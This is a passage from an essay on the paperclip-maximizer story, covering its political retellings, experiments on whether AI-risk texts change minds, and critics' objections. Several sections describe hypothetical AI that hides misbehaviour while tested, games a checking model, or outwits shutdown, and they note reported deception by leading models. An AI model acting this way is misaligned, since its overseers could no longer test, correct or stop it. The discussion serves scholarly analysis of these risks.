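Unlike Chiang's and Carr's essays, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a program of reform. O'Neill and colleagues are researchers in post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is itself misaligned with human well-being, so people can hardly expect it to produce aligned AI systems. They use the paperclip maximizer to show what is wrong with optimizing, and recommend "satisficing" instead, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one of them to an extreme.

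Their model for this is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the environment can bear. O'Neill and his co-authors find it harder to imagine a paperclip disaster from an AI told to bring humanity between the two rings than from one told to maximize GDP.

That seems right, because a limit on resource use rules out turning the planet into factories. But the AI would have to respect the limit, and the rings would have to include everything people care about. Otherwise, the AI could still sacrifice whatever the rings left out, as the gold-making machine sacrificed Midas's food. Bostrom had also warned that many plans can be good enough by a given standard and still be terrible.

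O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developers in a growing economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth, but they don't explain how. Developers train systems to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, and a company's pursuit of growth doesn't automatically become its product's goal. That pursuit affects safety more directly by influencing how long the company tests a system before selling it.

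### Eight retellings compared

The table applies the four questions from the missing-children case. Where a writer recommends no remedy, the last column gives the one the story most naturally suggests.

| Retelling | What goes wrong? | Who is at fault? | Who is hurt? | What remedy does it imply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (2014) | A machine wants ever more paperclips | Its programmers | Humanity | Better programming |
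| Urban (2015) | A robot keeps its simple goal as it becomes superintelligent | A startup racing its rivals | Humanity, starting with the engineers | Careful design and more time |
| Lantz's game (2017) | The player turns everything into paperclips | The player, and the people who trusted the AI | Humanity, out of sight | Don't trust an AI because it does favors |
| Chiang (2017) | Companies pursue growth at any cost | Executives who never question it | The public | Companies that consider the consequences |
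| Harari (2024) | A computer carries out its order exactly | The people who set the target | Humanity and, in his real cases, the targets of online hatred | Institutions that correct mistakes |
| Carr (2026) | People use up resources to build AI | The people building it | Everyone who needs those resources | Build less AI |
| O'Neill and colleagues (2026) | A growth economy produces AI that pursues growth | The economic system | People and the environment | Economic reform |
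| Associated Press (2026) | An AI follows an order to make paperclips | Whoever gave the order | Humanity | More careful wishes |

The victims are nearly the same in every row, but who is at fault changes, and the remedy changes with it, as in the missing-children case.

### Three readings and their remedies

The paperclip maximizer takes three main forms in the retellings: a machine that obeys too literally, a machine with alien aims, and a company or economy that maximizes profit.

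If a machine obeys too literally, better instructions can help, because people do set bad objectives. This remedy takes the least effort and is the easiest to explain. But the theorems about omitted features suggest that careful wording can't be enough for a very powerful maximizer. The remedy can also shift responsibility from companies to users, as Walsh's version of the Midas story does.

If the machine has alien aims that nobody chose, better wording won't help, and developers need better ways of giving a machine the aims they want. This reading doesn't lead to a single policy, because what people should do in the meantime depends on how soon they expect to find such methods and how much time they think is left. In 2015, Muehlhauser ended his reply to Urban by inviting gifted mathematicians to work on the problem at MIRI. Ten years later, MIRI still held that a misaligned superintelligence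 would wipe out humanity, but it was calling for governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, as *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes.

If the maximizer is a company or an economy, the remedy is to change what companies are rewarded for. Chiang asked only that companies reflect on what they were doing. O'Neill and his co-authors want to turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits, cap the energy that data centers use, and favor AI tools over agents that act by themselves. OpenAI's history shows how hard the first change would be. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm less than four years later, largely because it needed more money to compete. A reformer could reply that a single nonprofit will face this pressure as long as the economy around it stays the same.

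Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's position with those of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalized communities. They argue that each group's picture of the future narrows the policies it will consider. MIRI's leads to a halt or strict control, Andreessen's to deregulation, and the institute's to a redistribution of power. But they analyzed one text from each group, which can show that a picture of the future and a policy appear together, but not which came first. Someone who already wanted to reform capitalism, for example, would naturally prefer Carr's version of the paperclip story to the Associated Press's.

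The three readings are also compatible, and all three fit Urban's story. Robotica gave Turry a goal that left out everything except notes, trained it with ratings that might have taught it a different goal, and broke its own safety rule because of its competitors. If the company had been a nonprofit with no rivals, its engineers might have kept Turry off the internet for longer, but its goal would have been the same.

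## Do the stories change minds?

People who tell these stories usually assume that vivid examples persuade readers. Since 2016, researchers have run a handful of experiments on texts about AI risk, and most found that the text made people slightly more worried. But no published experiment appears to have compared the same text with and without the paperclips or King Midas, so researchers can only infer the stories' effect from texts that happen to contain them.

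### An essay about paperclips

Scott Alexander came closest to testing this in 2016, when he asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays and say how concerned they were about AI. His post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains that the last digit of a reader's birth date decided which essay they got, which is nearly as good as assigning them at random. Lyle Cantor's essay, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI," included the paperclip story. Tim Urban, Michael Cohen and Alexander wrote the other three essays on AI. As a placebo, the fifth group read a piece by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a computer simulation.

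Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure who had written the one they were given. Seventy percent finished their essay. Average concern about AI rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays raised concern more than the placebo essay did, but the differences among them were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

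This doesn't show that the four were equally persuasive. With 3,627 people in five groups, each essay had about 725 readers. If their answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.37 points between two essays, and would often have missed a smaller one. Since a whole essay changed readers' answers by only about half a point, the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a few paragraphs about paperclips.

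Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. These are the average answers on the same scale:

| How likely is it that ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
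| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The paperclip story is most relevant to the question about hostility, although "hostile" is a poor description of a machine that bears people no ill will. Answers to that question rose by 0.4 points, and so did answers to the question about superintelligence within a year, which has little to do with the story. Alexander suspected that people who became more worried in general had raised several answers at once, but the data were too noisy to tell.

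A month later, 2,347 people answered again, and about two thirds of the effect remained. Cantor's readers retained the least. Alexander attributed this to noise, and even if the drop was real, the paperclips may not have caused it. Cantor estimated that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others, and several readers complained that it was dry and academic. More than a third of the participants had also dropped out by then. It is also unclear whether Cantor's essay was the only one with a story. Alexander gives the title of Urban's first post, but the robot Turry appears in the second, which that group may or may not have read.

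The comments under the results are more informative about the story itself. Cantor had written that surely the machine would realize paperclips were a stupid use of the world's resources, and then asked, "But why do you think that?" One reader replied that she didn't think that. She had grown up on science fiction and assumed an alien mind would not think like a human one, so she felt patronized and stopped reading. Cantor answered that he had expected most readers to doubt that an AI could have such a stupid goal, and that the passage might still work on people who did.

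They may both be right. The paperclip story addresses a particular doubt, so readers who never had that doubt gain little from it. Alexander's readers were an unusual audience, since 60 percent already knew the debate fairly well and only about two percent had never heard of it.

Another commenter suspected that people might have reported a little more concern out of politeness, since they could usually tell which essays were meant to worry them and many were fond of Alexander. Alexander had guarded against this by asking only about half of them for their views beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier number to raise. That helps, but people who want to please him can still give a high number without having given an earlier one.

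### Short arguments, and the replies to them

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes a survey that tested much shorter texts on about 570 Americans in four rounds. The research group itself calls the survey small and scrappy. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. The researchers introduced one sham argument as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

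In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the rest kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for instance because people acquire catastrophic tools or because everything happens too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which the paperclip maximizer illustrates, came next. If that order is right, Ted Chiang's version of the story, with companies as the maximizers, might persuade more people than Bostrom's. But only about 45 people read each argument. Roughly nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

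The sham argument is another reason for caution. It raised estimates more often than two of the real arguments, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. People who call an argument compelling may therefore mean only that it seems well put or hard to dispute.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, though campaigners constantly use it. A commenter suggested this was because the text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, so someone who started at 20 percent and trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate. Participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11.

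In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall, and they concluded that the counterarguments had reversed the effect. This is plausible, but they were comparing separate rounds, and the first was small. The finding matters for the paperclip story because people seldom hear the story without a reply. Somebody soon asks why the owners can't just unplug the machine, and a short version of the story doesn't include an answer.

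### Choosing among warnings

Campaigners also want to know which warnings would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 one-line messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Fifteen times, each participant saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

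One message was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme. This suggests that telling a story doesn't guarantee success, although a single sentence with no plot is a poor test of stories like King Midas.

The method measures preference among messages, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. A person might find all 18 alarming and still have to rank three of them last. Picking a message also doesn't mean acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the risk to those jobs as political, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

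They also looked at Google searches between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even when prominent researchers issued public warnings. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Raine's case, like Adam Walsh's, has a named young victim and grieving parents, which the paperclip story lacks. Searches are a crude measure, though, since they jump with the news and may not lead to anything.

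A warning can have an effect by itself even if it is less effective than other warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with their opening text about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

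The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings on a ten-point scale rose by 0.31 in the third experiment, but this rise was no longer significant after a correction for the large number of tests. Relative to the scale, these shifts are about the size of Alexander's half a point, and they came from a few lines of text instead of a long essay. But Alexander asked again after a month, while Hoes and Gilardi measured only the immediate effect.

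The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, such as bias and misinformation. The results showed no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. This difference did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

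This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But the complaint is also about where governments, journalists and funders direct their money and attention. A questionnaire can't settle that, because survey participants don't have to choose between problems the way an official with one bill to draft does.

### Newcomers and a live audience

People new to the idea that AI could be dangerous should learn the most from a story. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence that newcomers' views do change more. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments,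 and then the audience asked questions.

Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
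|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The drop among the experts comes from two people, too few to generalize from. Kestin and Soares suggest, though, that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

The poll had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on some other subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began, 57 percent of the 89 put the risk at 40 percent or more. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Even in an anonymous poll, people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The speaker was also one of the two people who analyzed the results.

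Alexander's figures show the same pattern, but more weakly. Concern rose by 0.8 points among participants who knew only a little about the subject, compared with 0.5 overall, but he did not consider the difference meaningful. Neither study included many real beginners. At Harvard, only one of the 89 participants had heard nothing about the arguments.

### AI researchers

Specialists are harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," before and after reading one of four texts. The first was an excerpt from *Of myths and moonshine*, the 2014 comment in which Stuart Russell likened misaligned AI to the genie, the apprentice and Midas. The second was from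 Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," an older warning about several technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *Wired* article on preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention existential danger.

No text had a statistically significant effect. The experts found Russell's the most plausible and convincing, but neither it nor Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario changed their answers measurably more than the *Wired* article did. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The paper doesn't reprint the excerpts, so it is unclear whether the experts saw Russell's line about Midas. If they did, it was one sentence at the end of a technical argument.

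Field argues that many skeptical experts have not met the main ideas. A table in the paper shows that 63 percent of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, which is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it that well were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation is weak (−0.23). Learning the idea may make experts worry, or worried experts may read more about it.

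In a smaller study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), about 28 published machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. Their favorite was the opening of the series of posts in which Jacob Steinhardt defended thought experiments. Russell's comment came fifth, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on his argument about power-seeking came last. In written remarks, the researchers often objected to philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

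The study doesn't settle whether the stories put researchers off. Carlsmith's argument, which proceeds by numbered premises, did worse than Russell's comment with its three old tales, so leaving out the stories is clearly not enough to please this audience. Steinhardt's posts contain little about catastrophe, so a researcher could enjoy them without accepting anything controversial. Researchers could also see the authors' names and may have preferred work by people they respected. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the researchers were never asked whether they had changed their minds.

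Russell's comment also appears in the longest-running survey of AI researchers. In the 2016 edition, AI Impacts found that two thirds considered the problem he describes at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (AI Impacts, 2017) includes a version of his argument that ends with the same three tales. If the researchers saw that version, the tales did not stop most of them from taking the problem seriously. But no group saw the argument without the tales, so we can't tell from the survey whether they helped.

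Some researchers object to such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who declined to take part in a later edition because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk view for granted. His objection applies to any single figure for how worried people are, but less to a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because every group answers the same loaded question.

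### Wording and substance

An experiment on whether the stories change minds would have to vary the story and keep everything else the same. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead varied whether AI was described as if it were a person. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and edited each into two versions with the same facts. In one, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while in the other nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants had to pass a reading test, which left 815 of the original 900.

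The wording made almost no difference to their opinions. To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three articles on catastrophic dangers. These 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the readings changed their opinions about people losing control of AI, the danger in the paperclip story. The readings had little or no effect on how responsible they held users and developers for harm done by AI.

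Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. This suggests that calling the paperclip maximizer greedy or giving it a name like Clippy would change little. But a story also adds a culprit and an ending to an argument. Best's work on missing children suggests that those details shape what people want done, whereas experimenters have so far mostly measured how worried people are.

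### The missing experiment

Everyone in such an experiment would first read the same one-page explanation of why a capable AI might do harm without malice. Chance would then decide what came next:

| Group | Second part of the text |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | Nothing |
| Plain example | An AI that runs an electricity grid and cuts outages by loosening the safety limits |
| Factory | An AI that obeys an order to make as many paperclips as possible |
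| Laboratory | An AI whose training leaves it wanting tiny paperclip shapes that nobody asked for |
| Midas | The king who wishes that everything he touches should turn to gold |

A sixth group would read something unrelated instead of the explanation, to show what effect the explanation has alone. The four added passages should be equally long and equally easy to read. The plain example is included because any concrete illustration might help, and without it researchers could mistake that benefit for an effect specific to the paperclip story. The participants should include many people who have never heard the stories.

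Half of each group would then read a common objection, such as the claim that someone could switch the machine off. AI Impacts' first round suggests that an argument can seem persuasive until people read a reply to it, and a reply might weaken a story more or less than it weakens a plain explanation.

Besides measuring concern, the questions should ask participants how likely they find each of the four premises of the argument for danger: that people will build capable agents, that some will have the wrong goals, that such agents will seek power, and that they could succeed. Participants would also rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility, as Hou and colleagues had people do, and choose among remedies such as clearer instructions, better training methods, tighter control of companies, and a halt. To test whether they were willing to act, they would be offered a real petition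 to sign, as in Hoes and Gilardi's studies. A month later, they would answer the questions again and retell what they had read in their own words.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a story raises concern by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, less than half the effect of Alexander's essays. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand reduces the number, because researchers can then allow for where each person started. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, about 880 people per group are enough, or some 5,300 in all. If about a third drop out before the follow-up, as they did in 2016, the researchers would need to start with about 8,200, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

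Differences in what people think went wrong could be much easier to find. If 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of another chose clearer instructions as the remedy, about 350 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

This could test Yudkowsky's complaint about the factory version. If he is right, readers of that version should choose clearer instructions more often than readers of the laboratory version, and be less inclined to think that training methods need to change. Readers of the Midas story should favor clearer instructions even more. If the groups chose the same remedies, the long argument over which version to tell would matter much less than its participants suppose.

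The plain example might also do as well as any of the stories on the first day but worse after a month. In that case, the stories would be worth telling mainly because people remember them. The retellings would show how much of the argument people remember along with the story.

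## Did the stories make the danger easier to dismiss as fanciful?

A machine that conquers the world to make paperclips sounds ridiculous, and some well-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity have criticized the plot. They object that a machine that clever would not be so stupid, that nobody would give it so much power without testing it, or that the whole scenario is science fiction. If the stories provoke these objections, they may make the danger look sillier than it is, but critics might have raised the same objections without the stories.

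### Too clever to be so stupid

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting." His examples included the paperclips, Midas, the genie, the monkey's paw, and an AI that floods a town because its job is to maintain the water level behind a dam. In his view, these scenarios require people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can turn one element into another but can't work out what its makers meant. Pinker argues that intelligence consists of abilities such as balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker intends, so engineers could not build an intelligent AI and forget to include them.

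Earlier in the same essay, he had made a rather different argument against the fear that robots will enslave us. He wrote that being smart "is not the same as wanting something," because intelligence only finds the means to a goal, and the goal comes from elsewhere. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and it is the only starting premise the paperclip story needs, because if goals and intelligence are separate, a brilliant machine could have the goal of making paperclips.

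Pinker can avoid the contradiction if the machine's goal is to carry out its owner's request, since understanding language better would then make it a better servant. That describes a genie who hears a wish, but not Bostrom's 2003 machine, which nobody had asked for paperclips. It also doesn't describe another of Pinker's examples, an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. That AI's goal came from its training, not from a misread request, and happened to match the pictures, just as the delivery robot's goal happened to match the red doors. Understanding people better would not replace that goal.

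The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell came to the same conclusion from the opposite premise. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) objected to Stuart Russell's example of a climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people. She thinks that emotions, desires, common sense and a sense of self are so bound up with human intelligence that nobody could build a general intelligence without them. Such a machine would develop its goals by living among people, rather than having them "inserted," and would also learn the values and social judgment to restrain it.

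She supports this by citing Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not." Human neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but no one can use them directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might be just as unable to use its own circuits directly. If so, the imagined superintelligence, with human breadth and a calculator's speed and precision, may be impossible.

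Pinker and Mitchell can't both be right, because his explanation of why a clever robot wouldn't want to rule needs goals to be separate from intelligence, while her argument needs them to be inseparable. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove her view, and events since 2019 have gone partly against it. She expected general AI to take many decades, if not centuries. Language models have no childhood and no social life, yet Anthropic's model Claude helped Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A model that is bad at mental arithmetic can also write a program to do the sum. But these models learned most of what they know from human writing, which at least loosely resembles the upbringing she described.

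A version of the objection appeared in September 2026, during the argument over slowing AI development. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) wrote that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and so would not deliberately try to exterminate it. He gives no reason why an intelligent AI would value humanity. This argument also covers only deliberate extermination, while in the paperclip story people die because the machine has another use for their atoms. His fallback argument is more substantial. If one AI did turn on humanity, he expects people to have other AIs of similar power on their side.

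### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

The usual answer to Pinker is that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. Researchers at MIRI illustrated this in 2017 with an example from biology. People have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but learning this doesn't change what they want or lead them to decide that contraception is abhorrent.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made the same argument in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He imagined programmers who write a goal into a simple early AI, which then makes itself more intelligent. By the time it can understand what they meant, it already has the goal they wrote, mistakes included. They could try to avoid this by telling it to adopt the right values once it is intelligent enough to understand them. But they would have to code that instruction too, and the early AI would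 not understand what "the right values" meant.

This answers Pinker as a matter of logic, but it assumes that developers fix the goal before the machine understands anything. Developers of language models train the model to do what people ask after it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

That change is the basis of the most thorough challenge to MIRI's answer. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares should have become more optimistic after seeing GPT-4. His argument depends on keeping apart three things an AI might do:

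| The AI... | Did MIRI expect this to be hard? | Had GPT-4 done it? |
|---|---|---|
| understands what people value | No, not for a superintelligence | Largely |
| can reliably tell people which outcomes are good, when they ask | Yes, according to Barnett | Nearly as well as an average person, according to Barnett |
| cares about those outcomes | Yes | Barnett doesn't claim so |

Only the middle row is in dispute. An AI could understand human values and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or keep quiet. GPT-4 answered when asked, and its answers were usually sensible. Barnett inferred that developers would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use its answers as a tolerable statement of what people want. Developers would still have to make a powerful AI act on those answers.

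Barnett cited MIRI's stories to show that the institute had thought this would be hard. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes," a person wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's broom from *Fantasia*, remarking that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic." He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. If that is the difficulty, a machine that can name the missing things on request is real progress. Barnett did not expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

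Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have difficulty predicting what people approve of. He wrote that the hard part is getting an AI to have human preferences, not getting it to predict them. He said the stories about wishes were meant to show that what developers have to put into an AI's preferences is complicated, and that much can therefore go wrong. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

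Another reader proposed that developers no longer need to spell out human values, because a few words of code could tell the machine to ask GPT what is good. An opponent replied that a few words of code could also tell it to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody would call a solution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it.

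Another commenter granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would last if the models became much more powerful and ran unsupervised for a long time. A made-up example shows why power might matter. If one plan in every 10,000 is terrible but looks fine to the language model that checks it, an assistant that considers ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while a system that searches a million will find about a hundred. If those plans also produce more paperclips than the safe ones, a maximizer will pick one of them. A judge as sensible as an average person may therefore be good enough for a weak agent but not for a strong one. This applies only to an agent that searches for the highest score. An agent that proposes the kind of plan a sensible person would propose has no particular tendency to find the judge's mistakes.

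About a year later, Barnett restated his argument and said he had worded the post carelessly. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly imagined an AI rigidly following a goal someone gave it, such as making as many paperclips as possible, to a disastrous extreme. He stressed that language models, by contrast, don't just understand what the user meant but generally do it.

That seems right about current models, and it makes Pinker's objection stronger than it was in 2019, at least against the factory version of the story. It does much less to answer the worry that an AI could have a goal nobody gave it. A model can behave well because its goal is to do what its users want, or because it has another goal that has so far led to the same behavior, and watching it follow instructions may not reveal which. But Barnett's critics have the harder case to make, since they must explain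 why good behavior in millions of conversations should count for so little. One commenter asked them how they could know that a model was only predicting human preferences, and what evidence would change their minds.

The quarrel also shows that readers may not accept an author's account of what his story means. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay about the burning building, denying that it was a parable about AI. Some readers disagreed, including one who called the essay "a glorious parable about AI and genies" and preferred that reading to his. Readers had also resisted his attempt to replace paperclips with squiggles. They remember a genie who misunderstands, which is the idea Pinker found unbelievable.

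### Would anyone hand it the power untested?

Pinker also objects to how the stories portray people. He points out that rich societies have become obsessed with safety, and that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. He finds it absurd that the same societies would suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

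The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They imagine a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible." A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a machine without common sense would never get access to the world's resources. They consider this a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology.

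The argument works well against a machine that makes the same stupid mistake at every level of power. If an AI would turn the planet into paperclips because it takes orders too literally, it would have made a similar mistake with a smaller order first. But Bostrom's machine understands its situation. If it knew that people were testing it, it would have every reason to get paperclips in ways they accepted and wait until it was more powerful.

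More testing helps only up to a point. If a robot passes 1,000 independent tests, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 330 similar cases. But a robot that behaves well only while it is weak would also pass all 1,000, because no test in a paperclip shop would resemble the situation in which it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply. They accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behavior, but regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers already look for it in safety evaluations. They expect people to keep certain advantages: developers can examine a model's internal workings, other AI systems can help catch deception, and a bank or a factory has its own controls that don't depend on the AI's honesty. Someone who expects a superintelligence will answer that it could defeat all of these. That depends on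 how far ahead of its overseers it gets, and the paperclip story starts from the premise that it is far ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative," by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements could settle which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. This criticism is more useful than ridicule because it gives people a reason to investigate the risk, as astronomers did with YR4.

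Part of their case doesn't depend on the paperclip story. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative but argued that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the technology improves. They want many defenses against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks. Someone could accept all this and still think that a paperclip maximizer might pass its tests.

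*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a related argument, called "checkpoints for intervention," that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it weapons, or turn it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI that was killing them and switch off the computers.

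Swoboda and his co-authors think most of these chances would come too late. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could get money and allies, and might prevent anyone from reaching the switch. This conclusion follows largely from the definition of superintelligence, so it won't persuade a critic who doubts such a system is possible. The decision whether to build one is a more promising chance, because people would make it before anything could outwit them. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer was "Don't build one," which he offered as a reason not to worry. MIRI gives nearly the same advice out of worry, and wants governments to halt AI development.

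### The charge of science fiction

Some critics object to the kind of story it is rather than to any step in it. In the Associated Press article on doomsday scenarios that ABC News carried in September 2026, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade said that the arguments "don't really hold water." He called them sci-fi that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking" and helps AI companies recruit. Guerrero-Saade is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and belongs to a council that advises OpenAI on the most serious risks.

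His remarks follow a sentence about the worst cases that AI companies describe, so he may not have been thinking of paperclips. The danger could also be real even if the companies find it useful for recruiting, just as it could be real even if Ted Chiang is right about why executives like the story.

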